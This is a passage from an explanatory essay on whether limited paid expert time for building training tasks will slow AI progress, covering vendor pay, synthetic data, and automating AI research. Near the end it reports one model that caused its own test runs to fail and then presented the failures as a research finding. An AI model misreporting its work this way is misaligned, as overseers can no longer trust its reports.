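Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of data. After that, the results leveled off or got worse. At its best, the Olmo model won 88% of its helpfulness comparisons. After training on $1,000 of data, it won 79% and stopped mid-sentence more often.

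Human data was slow to help, but results kept improving as more was added. For helpfulness, $13,000 of data from the best human source beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. For summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. The Llama model won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data and 72% after training on its best synthetic data. The Qwen model won 41% before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to get back to where it started.

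Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. The team divided $13,000 between the two, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and the mixtures nearly always did worse on average than the better source alone. The team didn't try mixtures at smaller budgets or test whether a few human examples, chosen to correct specific weaknesses in the synthetic data, would do better than a general mixture.

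The $1.30 price is an estimate, but the pattern was the same at any price from $1.00 to $1.60. The model that judged the answers is a bigger source of doubt. It agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and both annotators were among the paper's authors.

### Why specialists may be different

These results are strong evidence that developers shouldn't pay crowd workers for ordinary preference judgments, but they provide much less evidence about whether to pay a cardiologist to work on a leading model.

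At $85 an hour, $1.30 pays for 55 seconds of an expert's time. An expert's comparison for GDPval takes over an hour, so $13,000 would buy at most about 150. Nobody has tested whether 150 expert comparisons, or the rubrics an expert could write in the same time, are more useful than 10,000 quick opinions from crowd workers.

The teacher models in the experiment were also at least as capable as the students. A post-trained version of Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, and the judge was several times larger than any model being trained. A frontier developer has no stronger model to write its examples. It buys expert tasks mainly where its best model fails, which is where that model's answers and judgments are least reliable.

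The comparison could also be unfair to synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the gains leveled off because every example came from one small model, and a better model might raise the limit. At the frontier, both the synthetic data and the people would be better, and the experiment can't show which would improve more.

### Learning from other models and from users

Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

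Distillation can also pass one company's expert data on to another. If OpenAI pays a tax lawyer to improve its model's answers, a rival that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit without paying the lawyer. This can happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that some web pages in DeepSeek's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

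Distillation lets several developers benefit from the same hour of expert work. It also makes exclusive data less valuable. A developer that pays four or five times the normal price to keep a task from its rivals may lose much of the advantage once they can train on its model's answers. But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up. The company with the best model in a field has no better model to learn from there, so it still needs another source of training signal.

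Users are another source of cheap data. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, whose programming software gives it user data that it can use to build training tasks. When a programmer keeps, edits or deletes a suggested change, or a lawyer corrects a model's draft, the developer presumably gets an expert's judgment without paying for the expert's time.

Most free signals are less informative. One of the human datasets Banerjee and colleagues tested inferred preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as better if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. All three models were less helpful after training on it, and filtering the data didn't fix this. Reddit users upvote jokes and early comments as well as good advice. Chatbot users may rate answers in a similar way, and a patient usually can't tell whether a reassuring answer about chest pain is correct.

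### Where experts are hardest to replace

Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution for individual fields. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Field | What checks the work | What experts still do | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Confirm that the code states the intended theorem | High |
| Contest mathematics and programming | Answer key or tests | Supply problems and answers once | High |
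| Everyday chat and summaries | Model judge | Check the judge occasionally | High |
| Professional software | Tests, for part of the job | Judge the design and close loopholes | Medium |
| Medicine, law and finance | Model with a rubric | Write criteria and look for errors in the grading | Low |
| Work with slow or private results | Little or nothing | Nearly everything | Very low |

A single rating for a field hides large differences between tasks. In medicine, computing can replace almost all the hours physicians would spend applying grading criteria, but few of the hours they spend setting them. As models take over applying the criteria, experts spend a growing share of their remaining time setting criteria and checking the models' grading.

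Checking a grader takes much less time than doing the grading. Suppose a developer wants to know, to within 3 percentage points, how often its grader agrees with experts, and the true figure is about 66%. It needs about 960 expert comparisons:

1.96² × 0.66 × 0.34 / 0.03² = about 960

The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. At one hour per comparison, the check costs about $82,000 in pay. The formula doesn't include the number of answers the grader will mark, so the check costs the same for ten thousand answers as for ten million.

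But a grader needs more than one check, because it can become less reliable during training, as it did in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Checking the grader five times in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would cost $18 million and take about 211,000 hours, about a fifth of the time needed to write 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each. The cost would grow with the number of occupations and checks, but not with the amount of computing between checks.

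## Are experts scarce?

Mercor's contractors work 211,000 hours, the time needed for those checks, in about five days. The Star reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, which is slightly above the $85 that Mercor's experts averaged in late 2025. In total, Mercor buys

$4,000,000 / $90 = about 44,000 hours a day

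### How many people is that?

If Mercor pays out $4 million every day, it pays for about 16 million hours of work a year, as much as 8,000 full-time workers do. Those payouts would require about $2.2 billion in annual revenue, which is close to the company's June run rate.

The number of contractors is less certain. Dzieza says 30,000 work in a week, not a day, which would mean about ten hours a week each. The total hours are the same either way. They would be higher if average pay were lower, but then more of the work would be the kind that doesn't need an expert.

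Both versions describe part-time work. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that some contractors keep their regular jobs, so Mercor can hire a lawyer for a few evenings without persuading her to leave her firm.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more than 800,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, about 860,000 for lawyers, 1.6 million for accountants and auditors, and 1.7 million for software developers. These total about 5 million. The table compares this number with several estimates of how much expert time AI developers buy. The estimates for the whole market assume that two thirds of the spending goes to the experts.

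| Estimate | Hours a year | Full-time workers | Share of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, at $90 an hour | 16 million | 8,000 | 0.2% |
| Mercor, at $50 an hour | 29 million | 15,000 | 0.3% |
| Whole market at $10 billion, at $90 an hour | 74 million | 37,000 | 0.7% |
| Ten times that market | 740 million | 370,000 | 7% |

The $10 billion figure is a rough industry estimate for 2025, and the market has grown since. Even so, developers use a very small part of the available expert time. The real pool is larger than 5 million because it also includes other professions, retired people and experts in other countries.

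A large order takes much longer to fill in a narrow specialty. If one lawyer in a hundred did this work for five hours a week, those 8,600 people would supply 43,000 hours, enough to write 4,300 rubrics a week at ten hours each. They could fill an order for 10,000 rubrics in a little over two weeks. The United States has perhaps 30,000 cardiologists. If one in a hundred took part for the same hours, they could write 150 rubrics a week, and the same order would take more than a year. A vendor could shorten that by recruiting one cardiologist in ten, but it would probably have to pay more than their ordinary work does.

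### What has happened to pay?

If experts were generally scarce, pay for the same work should have risen as developers bought more of it. Mercor paid contractors about $1.5 million a day in November 2025. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day, and by August 2026 Mercor was paying $4 million. Some of this growth came from customers that Scale AI had lost, so total demand for experts grew more slowly than Mercor's.

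Nobody publishes a record of how pay for the same work changed over this period. AITraining.jobs provides only a snapshot of rates for 3,988 open jobs, and a change in the median could just mean that vendors were advertising different jobs. The remaining evidence is individual cases, and most of the documented pay changes are cuts.

The clearest example is a project in which Mercor's contractors tagged Instagram videos for Meta. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor ended the project on November 11, 2025 and soon offered contractors a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21. Thousands of them joined the new project, although workers told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same.

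Katya, the unemployed writer, accepted $8 an hour less for a later project that was nearly identical to her first but also required her to find requests the model failed on. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed had seen pay fall and demands rise as projects went on. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reported that Scale AI contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid training and less work, and were increasingly leaving. Pay on Surge's platform, DataAnnotation, seems to have held steady. In April 2026 the newsletter Breaking Even This Week described the platform's rates for generalists, $20 to $50 an hour, as stable.

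Pay can also fall without any change in the hourly rate. A retail expert working for Mercor had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Some workers who ran over their target turned off the time-tracking software and finished for free because they feared losing the job. Someone who needs eight hours but records three and a half earns 56% less per hour worked.

At the high end, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) discusses work that pays even more. These figures don't show that pay is rising, because there are no earlier rates for the same jobs to compare them with. But they suggest that developers have trouble getting certain kinds of knowledge at ordinary prices.

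### Why pay fell while demand grew

One reason is that more people want the work. Handshake found in August 2025 that employers were posting over 16% fewer jobs on its site than a year earlier, and that each posting drew 26% more applications. Handshake was also recruiting its job seekers to make training data, so it benefited from the weak job market it described. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees among those who now train models. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) describes tens of thousands of technology workers in the same position.

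Many experts can't get enough hours. Katya applied for dozens of Mercor projects and got three. Foody says that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, and 30,000 is only 0.6% of that. Many of the rest may have signed up once and never qualified for anything, but Mercor evidently isn't short of applicants.

Work also stops and starts because developers' needs change, which has little to do with the supply of experts. A developer that finds its model is weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then pauses the project while it tests whether the batch helped. It may then ask for slightly different tasks, or only for organic chemists. Vendors keep a surplus of approved contractors on call for these changes, which costs almost nothing because they don't pay contractors for waiting.

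Low pay can also occur when experts are scarce, because only about half a dozen companies buy expert data in bulk, and confidentiality agreements prevent workers from telling a new employer what they have done. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence acts as the developers' "pricing power". If workers were scarce, however, buyers would have trouble filling low-paid projects, and Mercor filled the $16 project with thousands of people. This is good evidence of a surplus of workers for simple work, but no such evidence exists for cardiology or civil rights law.

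### Managing the work

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but called "maintaining quality while scaling" the "number one bottleneck". A researcher at a newer AI developer said that people who can oversee the work are hard to find. These overseers have to motivate contractors, check that they are who they claim to be, and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the job.

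Writing a good task takes knowledge of a field, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted skill at prompting models and a sense of how people use them. One suggested that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher does. Another thought the best candidates were people who had created benchmarks that others use. The United States has over 800,000 lawyers, but far fewer of them also have this experience.

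Vendors' management has not kept up with their growth. At Mercor, most managers were in their twenties and had little work experience. A television producer told Dzieza that when he asked for guidance, he received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." Lawyers, designers and scientists complained of contradictory instructions. An expert who has to guess what the customer wants may spend ten hours on an unusable rubric.

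Hiring more writers without hiring more reviewers can raise the share of faulty tasks. Suppose a vendor's writers submit 100 tasks, 20 of them faulty, and its reviewers read them all and catch 16 of the faulty ones. The developer receives 84 tasks, 4 of them faulty. The vendor then doubles the number of writers, who submit 200 tasks, 40 of them faulty. The reviewers can still read only 100 tasks and catch 16 faulty ones, so the developer receives 184 tasks, 24 of them faulty. The developer now has twice as many good tasks but six times as many faulty ones, and each faulty task may waste a lot of computing.

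### When experts use AI

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors, and one contractor told Cox, "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." No one knows how many have not been caught, so Mercor may be getting noticeably less than the 44,000 hours of expert time it pays for each day.

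Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Confirming this is slow and takes human time. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar. They look for repeated words, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern.

Tighter deadlines make the problem worse. When the retail expert's time per task fell to three and a half hours, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request too hard for a model to answer. She then used another chatbot to make the request sound more human. A vendor that cuts the time allowed for a task may therefore save money but lose the expert's own knowledge.

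Work done with AI can still be useful. A request that a chatbot helped to write can expose a real weakness, and the engineers at Mechanize openly use coding agents to build tasks. The danger is greater when a contractor copies a model's judgment, because the developer could have bought that judgment for about a cent, and it may contain the same mistakes that the expert was supposed to find.

Some contractors don't try at all. One told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. For preference judgments they may be right, because a few bad votes among thousands change little. But a rubric usually has one author, and if that person is careless, every attempt the model makes at the task gets an unreliable score.

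### Lawsuits and the Mercor breach

The legal disputes over contractors' pay and status could reduce the supply of experts, but they haven't visibly done so yet. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, and Scale AI was settling a similar case. If courts decide the workers are employees, vendors will have a reason to keep fewer people on standby and give each steadier work. That might well improve quality, since people who expect to stay have more reason to learn the job, but it would make it harder to find, for example, a thousand chemists for two weeks.

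Vendors could also recruit in countries with lower pay and weaker protections, as Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, points out. That would work better for tagging videos than for work that requires knowledge of American law. Minimum wages don't affect specialists who earn $85 an hour, but they have already slightly limited where Mercor recruits for lower-paid work. The $16 rate was below the minimum in California and some other states, and a Mercor supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively recruit there, although people already on the project could stay.

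The theft of Mercor's data in March 2026 gave experts a more personal reason to stay away. Breaking Even This Week reports that the theft exposed information about more than 40,000 people. Mercor requires video interviews and background checks, so it holds a lot of information about each contractor. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) counted at least seven class actions in the following weeks.

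Mercor could hardly have been paying out $4 million a day by August if large numbers of experts had left. The loss of Meta's business, which Dina attributes to the breach, reduced demand for experts, not their supply. However, people who were hard to replace could have left without much effect on the total. A cardiologist with a full-time job, for example, can leave more easily than an unemployed writer.

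Employers also have reason to worry about trade secrets. Foody acknowledged in late 2025 that contractors might reveal them, given how much work they submit. If a bank forbids its analysts to train models, the vendor loses people with current knowledge of banking and is left with those who have recently lost their jobs.

### Finding mistakes as models improve

Better models make expert time scarcer in another way, because experts need longer to find tasks the models can't do. The Information's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes an expert who each week could write three or four linguistics tasks that OpenAI's o3 model failed. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, he managed one or two.

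A worker with a master's degree in linguistics gave Dzieza a similar account. He had submitted three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to complete one. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. The two reports may describe the same project or even the same man, so they shouldn't count as two independent cases.

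If the expert in The Information's report worked 40 hours a week, his time per task rose from about 11 hours to about 27. At $85 an hour, pay per task would rise from about $970 to about $2,270, more than most developers pay for a finished task. If he finished only one task a week, the pay would be $3,400 per task.

This problem affects the search for failures much more than ordinary answers. The Information also describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions for biology PhDs, each of which took about two hours. For one question, they had to compare laboratory methods for measuring how changes in DNA affect gene activity and recommend one for a budget under $50,000. A biologist needs roughly the same time to write such an answer however good the model is. But if the model can already write it, the developer gains little by paying for it.

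Fewer people may also be able to do the work. The table uses the earlier example, in which one lawyer in a hundred works five hours a week. It assumes that as the model improves, fewer lawyers can find its mistakes and each useful task takes longer.

| Lawyers who can find mistakes | Number taking part | Hours a week | Hours per task | Tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,600 | 43,000 | 10 | 4,300 |
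| Best 10% | 860 | 4,300 | 20 | 215 |
| Best 1% | 86 | 430 | 40 | 11 |

All of these figures except the number of lawyers are invented, but they show how quickly a plentiful profession could become scarce. In the last row, the number of lawyers falls to a hundredth and the number of tasks to a four-hundredth. Higher pay could persuade more of the best lawyers to take part, but a vendor would first have to identify them.

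The developer might no longer need those tasks. If experts can't find mistakes because hardly any remain, the model has learned what they had to teach, and the developer can move to another field. This may have happened in linguistics. When the linguist looked for new work, vendors were asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and after five months he still hadn't found any work. But if the remaining mistakes are rare and serious, as when a model overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, the developer needs the few people who can spot them.

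Models also don't improve in the order people do. Dzieza's example is a model that can answer advanced physics questions but tells a traveler to change between train lines that don't connect. A commuter may still be able to correct a model after a physicist no longer can. Vendors advertise for chefs, private investigators and rental-counter clerks as well as people with doctorates, and some of what those workers know has probably never been written down.

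## Would a shortage of expert time slow AI progress?

If models can learn a job, such as a rental-counter clerk's, only from people who have done it, AI will spread only as fast as developers can pay those people to teach it. Daniel Kang, who estimated labeling costs with Yuxuan Zhu, predicts in *Feeding the machine* that getting good human data in each field will be the main bottleneck for AI. AI would then be a "normal technology", like the steam engine or the internet. It could change the economy enormously, but companies would have to buy data for each kind of work before automating it. For example, when the mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, existing models struggled, and a data company enlisted more than 50,000 people to label snores.

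A shortage of expert time could limit how good a model gets in any field, or how many fields it is good enough to use in. For example, a model could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still be useless for work at a rental counter. Kang's argument is mostly about the number of fields.

### Pre-baked skills

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, noted that developers were paying a supply chain of companies to teach models in advance how to use browsers and Excel, which he called "pre-baking". People don't rehearse every program they might need before they start a job. Patel argued that pre-baking was pointless if models would soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't.

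Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because each lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small job would need another round of training. If most work is like this, a developer could buy 1,000 tasks for every kind of work in the United States and still miss much of what people do at work.

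Patel considered the reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company or lab.

But his either-or is too strict. A developer could expect models to learn on the job within three years and still buy spreadsheet tasks today, because customers will pay in the meantime for a model that can use spreadsheets. The purchases are good evidence that current models don't learn as people do, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

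### If models make the tasks

The opposing view is that models will make their own training tasks, so developers will need fewer and fewer expert hours. Models already write much of the code for environments and can expand a few dozen handmade tasks into a large set. If a contract-law task takes 15 hours of lawyers' time and models do 90% of that work, the lawyers spend only an hour and a half on each task and can make ten times as many in the same time.

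That is a big improvement, but computing grows quickly too. If it triples every year and the number of tasks has to keep up, a tenfold increase lasts

log 10 / log 3 = about 2.1 years

At Anthropic's recent fourfold growth in spending, it would last about 1.7 years. After that, models would have to do 90% of the remaining work, and two years later, 90% of what was still left. The table shows how much expert time each task could take if a fixed group of lawyers had to keep pace with computing that triples every year.

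| Year | Lawyers' time per task | Share of the original hours that models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 hours | 0% |
| 1 | 5 hours | 67% |
| 2 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 89% |
| 3 | 33 minutes | 96.3% |
| 4 | 11 minutes | 98.8% |
| 5 | under 4 minutes | 99.6% |

Raising the automated share of the work from 98.8% to 99.6% cuts the remaining human work by two thirds, the same proportion as automating the first two thirds of the work. By the fifth year, a lawyer would have less than four minutes per task, barely enough time to read the request.

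The slowest step to automate therefore sets the limit:

greatest possible increase in tasks = 1 / (share of the hours that still need a person)

In the contract-law example, a lawyer spends two of the 15 hours reading the model's attempts and correcting the rubric. If models did the other 13 hours of work instantly, the same amount of lawyers' time could produce at most 7.5 times as many tasks. Growth in computing would match that increase in less than two years.

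The last step to need people will probably be judging whether a high-scoring answer was actually good. Models can produce environments very quickly, but a researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has a model write "a buggy website which isn't useful", so many bad environments are now in circulation and someone has to find the bugs. In mathematics a proof checker does most of that checking, so this step is already short, but in law a lawyer still has to do it.

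Other changes could lengthen or shorten the two years. When the market was an estimated $10 billion, developers were using less than 1% of the available hours of American doctors, lawyers, accountants and software developers. If they bought ten times as many hours and models did 90% of the work, the number of tasks could grow a hundredfold, enough for a little over four years. But better models make failures harder to find. The time the linguist who tested OpenAI's models needed per useful task rose from about 11 hours to about 27. If the same happened in law, the tenfold gain from automation would shrink to about fourfold and last only 15 months.

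The number of tasks may not have to grow as fast as computing, because each task can use more of it:

growth in expert hours needed = growth in computing × growth in hours per task / growth in computing per task

Models' attempts at tasks have been getting about five times longer each year. Suppose computing per task grows fivefold each year and total computing triples. If the expert hours behind each task double, developers need 1.2 times as many expert hours each year (3 × 2 / 5). If the hours per task also grow fivefold, developers need three times as many. No one has published a measurement of how expert hours grow as tasks get longer, and that growth rate could easily determine whether there is a shortage. Even if the supply of tasks fell behind computing, progress would slow rather than stop for most plausible elasticities of substitution between the two.

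### Teaching only AI research

A developer might not need to teach a model every occupation. It could teach the model AI research, then have it look for a training method that lets models learn other jobs from very little data. Developers already employ many of the best AI researchers, so they wouldn't need a vendor to find them.

A large AI company could afford the expert time needed to build training tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task in *TasteVal*, a test of research ability. At that rate, 1,000 training tasks would take 30,000 hours, or 15 people working for a year. If AI research consisted of 22 kinds of work, the number the US government lists for a lawyer's job, and each needed its own 1,000 tasks, building them all would take 330 people a year. That would take many researchers away from research, but paying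 them would be a small expense for a company that plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026.

In December 2025 Patel called this plan "super implausible", because an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also thought developers' own purchases counted against the plan, since a model doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills to automate AI research. But developers also sell their models to consultants, so these purchases are weak evidence about their plans.

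### Why Patel changed his mind

By November 2026 Patel had come to accept the plan. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects models to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that models have mostly automated proof, and that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics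 does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, while an AI developer wants to know whether a change in training produces a better model and can run an experiment to check.

He gives the transformer as an example, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers had already identified its main component, attention, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. A friend of Patel's who works in AI believes someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A model that continually combined known ideas and tested the results might find many such improvements.

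Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

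A pseudonymous blogger offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training later, in which case training tasks account for more of its speed-up and AI researchers for less.

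### Can AI "just automate data"?

The criticism of Patel that matters most for expert data came from Cindy Wu, who argued that a model can improve a score only after someone has defined one worth improving. Turning a vague goal such as good legal advice into a score takes data and environments, and Wu thought Patel had skipped this problem by "saying AI will just automate data".

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that some measures of general ability don't need experts from other fields. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. It could also train a model only on text from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity. Patel adds that machine-learning researchers have improved training data a great deal without knowing much about other subjects.

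His evidence is an experiment he ran with a student, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained models on every combination of the public datasets and training recipes of 2019 to 2025, and found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through wider collection from the web and better extraction and filtering.

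This doesn't answer Wu on professional work. Patel and Han studied small pre-training runs and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, so nobody had to judge the quality of work such as a legal memo. The video game is a better reply. If learning quickly is a single general ability, a developer can improve it with games and puzzles, and the resulting model can learn law as a trainee does. A senior lawyer would still have to correct its work, but the lawyer's firm would pay for that time, and a few corrections might replace thousands of graded attempts. No current model has shown this ability at a human level.

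### How good are models at research?

TasteVal measures one part of research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and chooses the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each of eight AI research tasks under the same conditions. They then compared the models with the best expert on each task.

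The main measure is a multiplier that compares the computing a model and an expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

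The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's result, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Models were reaching the expert's result much sooner, but the multiplier measures only how soon they reach it and doesn't capture how far they go beyond it. The plan requires a model to find a way of learning that no expert has found, so the slower measure may be more relevant.

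Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback. Models do worse when judgment is harder to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*, a different test with a similar name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

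Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. In October the two leading models met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the 65% score doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

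In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including newer versions of the two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a model meant to write and grade its own training tasks.

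### What happened in 2026

If a shortage of experts were already slowing every kind of progress, the gains of 2026 should have been small wherever developers couldn't get enough expert time. Mathematics is a poor test of this prediction because proof checkers need so little expert help. But its fast progress does show that a shortage of experts need not limit a model's best performance in fields with good automatic checks.

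Pre-training results test Kang's claim more directly. Zhu and Kang predicted that human data would become the bottleneck, assuming that gains from more pre-training had seemingly leveled off. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes these figures as proof that the gains continue. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the models' average loss per token fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

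Little of these gains comes from expert data. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage for which developers buy most of their tasks. Earlier training may still include some expert work, because developers also train on successful attempts at tasks before reinforcement learning begins. It is also unclear how long the faster pace will last. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pre-training and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would be a single jump and not a lasting trend, but a shortage of time from experts such as lawyers and cardiologists still wouldn't have slowed it.

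However, a better base model is only part of a better product. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The reverse may have happened in 2026. METR found that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two indexes of general capability did not, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

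We would expect this mismatch if a shortage of good tasks kept developers from making full use of their better base models. But METR offers another hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss data also cover only OpenAI's models on code, so the mismatch is weak evidence of a shortage.

AI agents also improved quickly at professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent still fails on most projects, but the top success rate grew more than sixteenfold in about a year. Expert time therefore did not keep progress on professional work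 nearly at a standstill in 2026.

The rise doesn't prove that experts are unnecessary, because developers were buying far more expert work at the same time. Those purchases may have produced the gains, or better base models might have produced most of them anyway. Finding out would require comparing fields in which developers bought a lot of data with similar fields in which they bought little, but no developer has published its spending by field.

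The remaining failures often involve the kind of judgment that experts are paid to write down. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. Surge sells data that might correct such mistakes, so it has a reason to look for them, but a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline.

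### The best model and the number of jobs

Patel still believes AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about whether a model has to be good at many jobs before it can transform AI research. If that isn't necessary, a shortage of experts could slow the spread of AI through the economy for a few years and have little effect on the most advanced research.

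A shortage of expert time would matter most for jobs that are hard to check or bring in little money. *Feeding the machine* reports that, according to vendors, demand is greatest where work is both valuable and easy to verify, with software first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is popular but has proved harder to verify. Developers would pay for data on rental counter work much later, if at all.

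How long developers will need to pay experts depends on when, if ever, automated research produces a model that learns on the job. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, developers could be paying experts for well over another decade, and companies like Mechanize will still have plenty of tasks to sell.
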